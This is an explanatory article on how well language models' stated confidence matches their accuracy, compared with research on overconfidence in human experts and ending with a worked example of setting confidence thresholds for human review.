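*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 tuned open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,271 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 617 from TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make the wrong options tempting. Shen used a single prompt to ask for the letter of an answer and a whole number for confidence. The right option always came first in the initial version of TruthfulQA, so always choosing the first letter would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

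The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
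| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models express more doubt. The Qwen2.5 figures for ARC fit this well. Assuming all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence rose from 83% to 94% between the smallest model and the largest, while accuracy rose by 58 points.

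This kind of calibration gets worse on harder questions. Qwen2.5 14B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.023 on ARC, but on TruthfulQA its accuracy was 13 points lower and its ECE was 0.129.

In some families, larger models' confidence was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly. AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance, for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the highest value in the study was 0.655. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right with an AUROC of 0.509, so its wrong answers came with about as much confidence as its right ones. The overconfidence gap narrowed sharply as models got larger, but confidence on wrong answers stayed high.

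### Few models earn a guarantee

Rescaling can lower a model's stated confidence, but one method, temperature scaling, fails on the weakest models. Shen divided the log-odds of the stated confidence *c*, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), by a temperature. A higher temperature moves every confidence towards 50%, but can't move one from above 50% to below it. If a model is always more than 50% confident and its accuracy *a* is below 50%, its ECE will therefore stay above 0.5 − *a* at any temperature. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, this lower bound is 0.276, and the best temperature Shen found gave 0.283. The same thing happened in eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

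Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can push confidence below 50%. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, it reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. Neither method could improve the model's AUROC.

Shen then tested whether the rescaled confidence could decide which questions a model should answer and which it should pass to a person. For each combination, 200 questions with known answers were available to choose a threshold, and the model would answer only when its confidence reached that threshold. The threshold had to guarantee, with 95% certainty, that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three combinations qualified:

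| Model and questions | Share it would answer | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model qualified when Shen lowered the limit to 10%, even though one had an error rate of 8.1%. Such a strict limit is hard to certify with 200 questions, because a model that gets 16 wrong (8%) could easily have a true error rate as high as 12%. The guarantee also holds only for questions like those 200. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

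### Holding accuracy equal

Since accuracy accounts for so much of the improvement, it would help to compare models of different sizes that are right equally often. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) did this in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They used science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, so each model was right on 54.3% of the questions kept.

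On these questions, the Brier score got much worse from Llama (8 billion parameters) to Gemma (12 billion), and worsened less from Gemma to Phi-4 (14 billion). On the full set of questions, the Brier score improved with size, from 0.423 for Llama to 0.387 for Gemma and 0.265 for Phi-4, as accuracy rose from 36.6% to 52.6% and 68.0%.

Hager and colleagues point out that their filter probably leaves only questions so easy that every model gets them right or so hard that none does. This excludes the questions in between, where a larger model's extra knowledge should matter most. The three models also come from different developers, so size is only one of many differences between them.

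The apparent effect of size could also come from how Hager and colleagues measured confidence. They trained a linear probe on each model's internal state to predict whether its answers were right, using about 1,000 easy questions on which every model scored above 90%. A better model makes fewer mistakes on such questions, so its probe has fewer mistakes to learn from. In a separate test on Llama alone, training the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly worsened its Brier score on graduate-level science questions from 0.542 to 0.743. When the researchers added random noise inside the models to create extra mistakes for the probe to learn from, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size.

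The comparison is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more overconfident, and better evidence that much of their advantage in ordinary Brier scores comes from being right more often.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A useful confidence figure should stay the same when someone rewords the request and change when the model gives a different answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on 11 models, mostly open ones with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used ten ways of measuring confidence and four sets of factual questions. To test the first property, they made ten mild changes to the instructions, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". To test the second, they sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence in answers that meant the same thing with the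 confidence in answers that meant different things.

Most measures hardly changed with the wording or the answer. A model that always states 95% confidence would be perfectly robust to rewording, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure, scored 0.98 out of 1 for robustness to rewording and 0.07 for sensitivity to a change of answer. Its ECE was 0.61.

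A simulation in the same paper shows how ordinary scores can miss this. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence measure based only on the difficulty of each question, not on the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero. Confidences reused from earlier checkpoints of base models did about as well for the same reason.

Larger models did slightly better on these measures, but the benefit varied with the model family and the way of measuring confidence. ECE, Brier score and AUROC also mostly improved with size, though less than in earlier studies. Xia and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a stronger effect because they often used only one or two ways of measuring confidence, such as token probability or stated confidence.

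### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record for leading models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists accuracy beside a calibration error. This error is a root mean square (RMS), which resembles ECE but gives more weight to large errors:

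$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \text{RMS}^2 \le \text{ECE} \le \text{RMS}.$$

The lower limit holds because no bin can be off by more than 1. These limits make it possible to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of doubt. The overconfidence gap can't exceed the RMS error, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus that error. If a model were certain of every answer, its RMS error would equal its share of wrong answers.

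The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the model names for several of the 2026 scores. The table covers three developers from early 2025 to spring 2026, and its last two columns are derived from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if certain of everything | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
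| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 54% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 96% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 65% | 86% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% | 83% |

Calibration error fell by 37 to 51 points for all three developers, though the reasons differed. For Google's Gemini models, higher accuracy seems to explain the entire drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was only three points lower than it would have been if the model had been completely certain of every answer, so it was probably almost as confident as earlier versions.

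OpenAI's models became less confident at first. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 2.7%, so its calibration error was almost certainly all overconfidence, in which case its average confidence was between 82% and 92%. GPT-5's was at most 75%. After that, calibration error fell mainly because accuracy rose. The February 2026 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives GPT-5 Pro an accuracy of 31.6% and a calibration error of 49%. GPT-5.4 Pro was 13 points more accurate and its error was 11 points lower, about what one would expect if its confidence had hardly changed.

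In Anthropic's figures, calibration error fell by 19 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while accuracy rose by only 10. About half of the fall therefore probably came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, however, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 36.2% and calibration error rose from 46% to 47%.

By late November 2026, the best score on the list was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. A model that was certain of every answer would have had an error of 45% at that accuracy, so even the leader may have been almost always certain. The next model was right on 46.5% of questions, practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its calibration error was 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. Its average confidence can't have been above 67%. Since the two models were about equally accurate, the lower error must come from lower confidence.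 Further down the list, five models also had similar scores, between 19% and 22%, but their calibration errors ranged from 34% to 72%.

### What the exam's history leaves open

Part of the improvement since early 2025 comes from how the exam's creators chose its questions. They accepted a question for human review only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This filter makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of 1,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong. On an exam made up of those 100 questions, it would be 90% confident and never right. Later models were not used in the filtering, so their calibration error would have been lower even if they had been no better at judging their answers. This affects comparisons with GPT-4o and its contemporaries much more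 than comparisons among the 2026 models.

Mistakes in the answer key, by contrast, make models look more overconfident than they are, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. This matters more as accuracy rises. The exam's creators have been correcting the questions, and in September 2026 they released a new version of HLE-Rolling, the edition they keep updating.

Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it always answered wrongly with 0% confidence, and an error of 100% if it always answered correctly with 0% confidence.

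The overconfidence gap on this exam has narrowed since early 2025. Confidence on wrong answers fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5, unless GPT-5 was more confident when wrong than when right, but the Gemini models show no sign of a similar fall. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so it can't show whether discrimination improved.

The newest models are now mostly tested on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of them correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These results are reported without calibration errors, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, lists only accuracy as the score for HLE-Diamond. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy alone limits its overconfidence gap there to about 20 points, so it is unknown whether the model is any less sure of the answers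 it gets wrong.

### Declining to answer

Developers' own reports do little to fill this gap. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the nine they reviewed, although they describe their review as illustrative and may have missed isolated cases.

Some factual tests instead measure doubt by letting models decline to answer and counting wrong answers separately. Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a private set of 3,000 open questions. In the company's overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations (here, false answers) for 5%. Both measures are needed because a model could avoid every false answer by declining every question.

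Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A model with exactly 45% accuracy and that rate would have to decline more than half of the questions, whether the 4.2% refers to all questions or only to those it didn't get right. Most of the declined questions would be ones the model would otherwise have had to guess.

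This result differs greatly from Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-certainty on Humanity's Last Exam, but the two results don't show that Google's models have become better calibrated. The tests use different questions, and one lets a model decline to answer while the other asks it to state its confidence as a number. A model could learn to decline obscure factual questions and still write "95%" after every answer it gives. Running both generations on the same questions, with the option to decline and a stated confidence for each answer, would show whether a model that declines more often is also less confident in the answers it gives.

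## How confidence and accuracy develop in human experts

Psychologists were comparing people's confidence with their accuracy decades before language models existed. They usually ask people to answer a question and then say how likely they are to be right, so their results are best compared with a model's stated confidence, not with its token probabilities or how often its sampled answers agree. Reading about a case, practising a task and spending years in a profession all add knowledge, but they don't all have the same effect on the gap between confidence and accuracy.

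### How confidence grows as people learn

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*, Oskamp (1965, reprinted in 1982) gave a war veteran's life story in four parts to 32 people: eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. After each part, they answered the same five-option questions about the veteran and rated their confidence from 20% (a guess) to 100%. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time and 33% confident on average. After the last, they were right 28% of the time and 53% confident, so the gap had grown from seven points to 25.

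Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, adds that the change in accuracy was not statistically significant and that more than 90% of the readers were overconfident by the end. The psychologists' ratings didn't differ significantly from the students'. Because the questions stayed the same, a change in difficulty can't explain the growing gap. But accuracy never rose far above the 20% that guessing would give, so the story may have contained little that helped with the questions. The experiment shows that people can become more confident from information they can't use, but it doesn't show that information in general makes people overconfident.

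Beginners can become overconfident after very little practice. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, had people learn tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The participants were not overconfident at first. They started out 55% accurate and rated themselves 50% accurate, according to Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*. After a few cases, their confidence jumped well ahead of their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning traced the jump to error-filled theories that people formed from those few cases. Later cases contradicted the theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, but then confidence began to rise again.

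A short lesson can have a similar effect. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 undergraduates to diagnose illnesses such as measles and meningitis from symptoms revealed in three stages. One group had no lesson, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. The table shows the overconfidence gap in points.

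| Symptoms revealed | No lesson | Five-minute lesson | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| Second stage | 14 | 36 | 8 |
| Third stage | 23 | 37 | 3 |

Averaged over the stages, the gap was 16 points larger after the short lesson than after no lesson. But accuracy was also nine points lower, so only about seven of the 16 points came from higher confidence. A second experiment with the same students gave better evidence that the lesson raised confidence, because the gap was still 12 points larger after the short lesson even though accuracy didn't differ between the groups. In this experiment, the students could also ask for more symptoms. After the first stage, those who had taken the short lesson asked for more in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

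Hong and colleagues call the group that kept the sheet "expert-like", but it was no more accurate than the group with no lesson, so its small gap between confidence and accuracy is weak evidence about real expertise. The sheet may have lowered confidence by reminding students how many diseases share the same symptoms. The gap appeared to grow from stage to stage, but the growth was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly repeat Oskamp's result.

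Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, set out to compare how fast people learn their ability with how fast their confidence grows. They had 410 people play an anagram game with three levels. After passing a level, players could keep their winnings or risk them on a harder one. On the easy first level, 87% passed, although average confidence during the level was only 77%. Of the 275 who went on to the middle level, 85 (31%) passed. Just before starting it, players in the two groups for which the paper gives figures put their chances of passing at 60% and 56%.

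In the game studied by Levy-Garboua and colleagues, players became overconfident because the task got harder and their confidence did not fall enough to match. Their confidence fell during the first four rounds and then returned to about where it had started. These results differ a little from the researchers' conclusion that people learn to be overconfident faster than they learn their true ability.

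The study also found that earlier confidence strongly predicted later confidence among players who went on to the middle level. But earlier confidence did not predict whether they passed, once the analysis accounted for how well they had been playing.

### Experts compared with novices

People who know more are more confident, but the difference in confidence is usually smaller than the difference in accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes 16 sets of results on questions with two options, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in full in 1977. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people did notice when questions were hard, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

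People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. When people had to judge whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, they were right 53% of the time, close to chance, but were 68% confident. Plous reports that confidence and accuracy matched best when people were right about 80% of the time, and that people often became underconfident above that level.

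Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether people are better calibrated in the subject they study. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better on psychology, so studying the subject had not made them better at judging which of their answers were right.

Experts can also use their knowledge to give more precise answers instead of more reliable ones. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to answer 40 questions with ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry. Each group was therefore expert on one topic and novice on the other,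 so general differences between the groups, such as age, can't easily explain the results.

On questions about percentages, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a range that extends a distance *h* on each side of the estimate contains the truth with probability

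$$2\,\Phi(h/\sigma) - 1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of *h* to σ matters, so an expert who halves both the typical error and the width of the range is exactly as overconfident as before. A rate of 90% requires *h* to be 1.64σ, and a rate of 44% corresponds to 0.58σ. On this assumption, the experts would have needed ranges almost three times as wide.

Experts did somewhat better than novices on questions about quantities. Their ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with 36% for novices, but both figures were far below 90%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this advantage was an exception, because the true values for the industry questions averaged more than 27 billion and the novices may have struggled with such large numbers.

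McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students, who predicted that experts' ranges would contain the truth 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48%. The students were roughly right about novices but expected experts to be far better calibrated than they were.

The most direct evidence on how confident experts are when they are wrong comes from *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024), which compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall and more confident in their correct answers. They were also at least as confident in their wrong answers, and sometimes more so. Experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right, according to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research.

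However, experts probably make different mistakes from novices, so their higher average confidence on errors doesn't prove that they became more certain of any particular wrong answer. The same is true of models at different stages of training.

Han and Dunning also found that experts' resolution was about as low as nonexperts'. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and it can't exceed accuracy times the error rate. The maximum is 0.25 for someone right half the time but only 0.16 for someone right 80% of the time. Equal resolution could therefore mean that experts came closer to their maximum. AUROC, which doesn't have this limit, would allow a fairer comparison.

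Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that true experts were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have, while people who considered themselves experts were more likely to. In medicine, *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* found overconfidence at every career stage, with the poorest calibration among medical students. On ten melanoma cases, participants were right 62.8% of the time and 69.2% confident. That gap is fairly small, but they missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing in 12.1% of these cases.

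### When feedback helps

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe rain forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected across the country in 1967 and 1968, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each time period. The average distance between the forecast probability and the actual frequency of rain was three percentage points for the period immediately after a forecast, and five points two periods later. This is the same kind of measure as ECE, and a model with an ECE of 0.03 would count as very well calibrated.

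In 1951, eight professional weather forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were protecting themselves, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Allan Murphy, who studied weather forecasts, credited forecasters' later improvement partly to years of practice with probabilities.

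Plous also reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, and notes that all these groups get regular feedback on their judgments. Physicians who estimated the probability of pneumonia were substantially overconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such practice in life. Comparisons between professions are only weak evidence that feedback reduces overconfidence, because professions differ in much more than feedback. Doctors may also have good reason to overstate the chance of a dangerous illness.

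Training experiments provide a better test. In a 1958 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Adams and Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each of five sessions, 14 participants saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Their average calibration error fell by 48%, while the average error of six people who didn't get this feedback rose by 36%. In a later experiment, four days of feedback on other tasks improved people's calibration on the word task.

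The kind of feedback matters. In 1962, Oskamp trained two groups of 14 undergraduates to judge from personality test results whether hospital patients were there for psychiatric or medical reasons. One group learned simple rules for judging and heard how many answers were right. The other saw its calibration results and discussed how to improve them. The last column shows a score that works like ECE.

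| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To improve accuracy | 67% → 73% | 78% → 78% | 0.17 → 0.10 |
| To improve calibration | 68% → 68% | 78% → 74% | 0.15 → 0.11 |

Both kinds of training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by a similar amount, but only calibration training changed how confident people were. The other group narrowed the gap by being right more often.

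Years of precise feedback on performance may not eliminate overconfidence in tournament chess players. Their Elo ratings rise or fall after rated games depending on the results and the strength of their opponents. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, players thought their true ability was 89 points above their rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent should score about 63% against them.

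Only 11.3% of the overconfident players reached their claimed rating within a year, which is evidence against the explanation that they were improving faster than their ratings showed. The highest-rated players were well calibrated. The others were probably overconfident because ratings measure how well people play, and nothing in the game penalises players for overestimating their own rating. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can compare their stated probabilities with the weather that follows.

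Even feedback on confidence has limits. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 two-option questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people who had already received 3 or 11 sessions of calibration feedback, and 8 people who had studied or worked on overconfidence research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

| | Untrained | Trained with feedback | Researchers |
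|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence gap | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Share of answers given 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity to difficulty is the change in average confidence between hard and easy questions, divided by the change in accuracy, and its ideal value is 1. The trained group was much more careful about claiming certainty than the untrained group, but no better at adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of the question. The researchers were better at this, though still far from ideal, and they had overcorrected and become underconfident. Training had mainly taught people to lower their confidence in general, which is easier than learning which questions to be unsure about.

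### How much is a statistical artefact?

Random error alone can produce some of these patterns, including the hard-easy effect, even when people have no tendency towards overconfidence. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of answering each of half the questions in a test correctly and an 80% chance for each of the rest. The person judges which kind each question is and reports 60% or 80% confidence, but randomly misjudges a quarter of the questions of each kind. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70% overall, but the person is overconfident on the hard questions (65% confidence, 60% accuracy) and underconfident on the easy ones (75% confidence, 80% accuracy).

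Regression towards the mean causes the hard-easy effect. Any imperfect estimate of difficulty tends to be too close to the average, so confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves say the effect can be seen this way.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also identified an artefact in their own earlier work. Researchers had often sorted questions into hard and easy by how many participants got them right, then used the same answers to measure calibration. Questions that people got wrong by bad luck went into the hard group, which made people look more overconfident on hard questions. In their 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff instead sorted questions by content before looking at any answers. For instance, it should be harder to tell which of two cities has more people when their populations are similar. The hard-easy effect was still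 striking, so the sorting artefact can't explain all of it.

The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which is likely to draw confident wrong answers. A test with too many such questions will make even sensible people look overconfident, much as the filter on Humanity's Last Exam did for early models. But Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found the same hard-easy effect when people compared things they could see, where misleading facts can't explain it.

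A similar objection applies to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. If researchers sort people by their score on a single test, the lowest group will include some who were merely unlucky and whose self-ratings will look too high. According to Silicon Canals, Gignac and Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that much of the effect comes from this regression to the mean and a general tendency for people to rate themselves above average. Another explanation, from Levy-Garboua and colleagues, is that a given task is harder for less able people, so the hard-easy effect makes them more overconfident.

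These objections are strongest against comparisons between high and low performers, or between hard and easy questions. Regression could partly explain why low-rated chess players overestimated themselves most. But regression moves estimates towards the average without raising the average, so it can't explain why the chess players rated themselves 89 points too high on average. It also can't explain why Oskamp's readers became more confident in their answers to the same questions, or why ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so less than half the time.

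### How far the comparison with models goes

Experts and models are most alike in that both can have a smaller overconfidence gap and still be very sure of their wrong answers. Han and Dunning's experts were less overconfident than nonexperts because they were right more often, and larger assistants were less overconfident than smaller ones for the same reason. Human and machine learning don't need to have anything in common for this to happen, since any person or model can make fewer mistakes without becoming more doubtful about the ones that remain.

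Feedback affects people and models in some similar ways. A chess player's results act like a reward for correct answers, because they improve play without directly correcting self-assessment. Calibration feedback is more like a proper scoring rule, because it shows people when their stated probabilities are wrong. Adding such a rule to a model's reward greatly reduced overconfidence on the training task. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, as it did for Adams and Adams's participants. The evidence from models is stronger in one respect, since researchers can train copies of the same model with different rewards. People and models can also fail in the same way. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group became less confident overall without becoming more sensitive to difficulty, and one model trained with a Brier reward improved its ECE without getting better at telling its right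 answers from its wrong ones.

Models can be much less sensitive to difficulty than people. The small model that Ferdous tested had a sensitivity of about 0.04 between clean photographs and near darkness, compared with 0.37 for untrained people on a different task. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different and it includes only one model.

Oskamp's readers are only weakly comparable to models that reason longer before answering. The readers received new information about the patient, while a model that reasons without a search tool gets only more of its own text. The readers' accuracy also hardly changed, whereas longer reasoning often makes models more accurate and narrows the gap between their confidence and accuracy. The closest parallel is with questions that a model gets wrong at every level of effort, on which o3-mini became more confident as it reasoned longer. Giving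 a model Oskamp's case history one part at a time would test the comparison better.

There is even less evidence of a beginner's surge in models. Base models can become well calibrated on ordinary text early in pretraining and stay that way as they learn more. The faulty theories that Sanchez and Dunning's beginners formed after a few cases resemble the chance patterns that a statistical model learns from a small sample. But overconfidence from such patterns should shrink steadily as the sample grows, whereas the beginners started without overconfidence, and their confidence began to rise again after levelling off.

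Human studies can show that confidence and accuracy often diverge during learning, but they can't show why this happens in a model or which stage of training is responsible. A classifier trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower a loss, keeps becoming more confident after it has learned all its training examples. The mathematics that explains this doesn't apply to a doctor or a chess player, because people don't learn by gradient descent.

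A model's stated confidence may also be partly a habit of wording. Preference tuning can reward confident phrases whether or not the answer is right, and a model may write "95%" because such figures are common in its training data. People also adjust what they say to their audience, as the Salt Lake City forecasters may have done, but they seem more willing to act on the confidence they state. In experiments from 1977 that Plous describes, 39 of 42 people said they would bet money on answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1, even though they were so overconfident that they would have lost money. By contrast, the small language models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often turned down bets that their own stated confidence made favourable. The bets were not the same, but the difference suggests that people's stated confidence is more closely tied to their actions than models'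 is.

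## How far to trust a confident answer

Suppose a company sends out an AI model's answers unchecked whenever the model is more than 90% confident, and has people review the rest. It then switches to a more accurate model and keeps the same rule. Suppose also that reviewers catch every error in the answers they see. The figures below are invented.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
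|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 250 | 100 |
| Sent out unchecked | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong among those | 25 (5%) | 63 (7%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 225 | 37 |

The newer model makes far fewer errors and leaves the reviewers a fifth of the work. But the number of errors that reach customers rises from 25 to 63, because the newer model is highly confident in 63% of its errors, compared with 10% for the older one.

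High confidence is evidence that an answer is right only if the model is confident more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confident})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{confident} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

For the older model, this gives odds of 3 × 6.3, or about 19 to 1, so a confident answer is right 95% of the time. For the newer one, it gives 9 × 1.5, or about 13 to 1, which is 93%. The older model's confident answers are right 20 points more often than its answers overall (75%), while the newer model's are right only three points more often (90%). If the company moves to harder questions, on which each model is right half the time, and the last fraction stays the same, a confident answer from the older model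 would be right 86% of the time, and one from the newer model only 60%.

### Repairing the rule

Raising the threshold helps if the model's more confident answers are still more accurate above 90%. Suppose the newer model is at least 99% confident in 600 of the 900 answers and gets 15 of those wrong, along with 48 of the other 300. With a threshold of 99%, only 15 errors would get through, and people would review 400 answers instead of the original 500.

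If the model gave all 900 answers the same confidence, no confidence threshold could separate them. To get back to 25 errors, the company would have to review 543 of them at random, in addition to the 100 answers it already reviews. An independent check that caught 60% of the 63 errors would also leave about 25.

How many errors are acceptable depends on what they cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who spends *V* minutes checking a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of missing it is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A found error costs *R* minutes to fix, and a missed one costs *c* minutes later. With an error rate of *q*, the expected cost is

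$$V + q\left[R + (c-R)\,e^{-V/\kappa}\right], \qquad \text{lowest at} \qquad V = \kappa \ln\frac{q(c-R)}{\kappa}.$$

At that point, the share of drafts with a missed error is κ/(*c* − *R*), which doesn't depend on *q*. A better model therefore saves checking time but lets just as many errors through, until its error rate falls below κ/(*c* − *R*) and checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, so that threshold is 0.85%. With those times, the company should not have sent out either model's confident answers unchecked.

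The formula also shows why trusting a model too much is worse than trusting it too little. If people believe the error rate is a tenth of its true value, and the true rate is above 8.5%, they save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall after counting the errors they miss. If they believe it is ten times its true value, they lose only about seven minutes. These figures depend on how Lijo models the search for errors, but the conclusion that too much trust is worse holds more generally.

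### Rescaling doesn't add information

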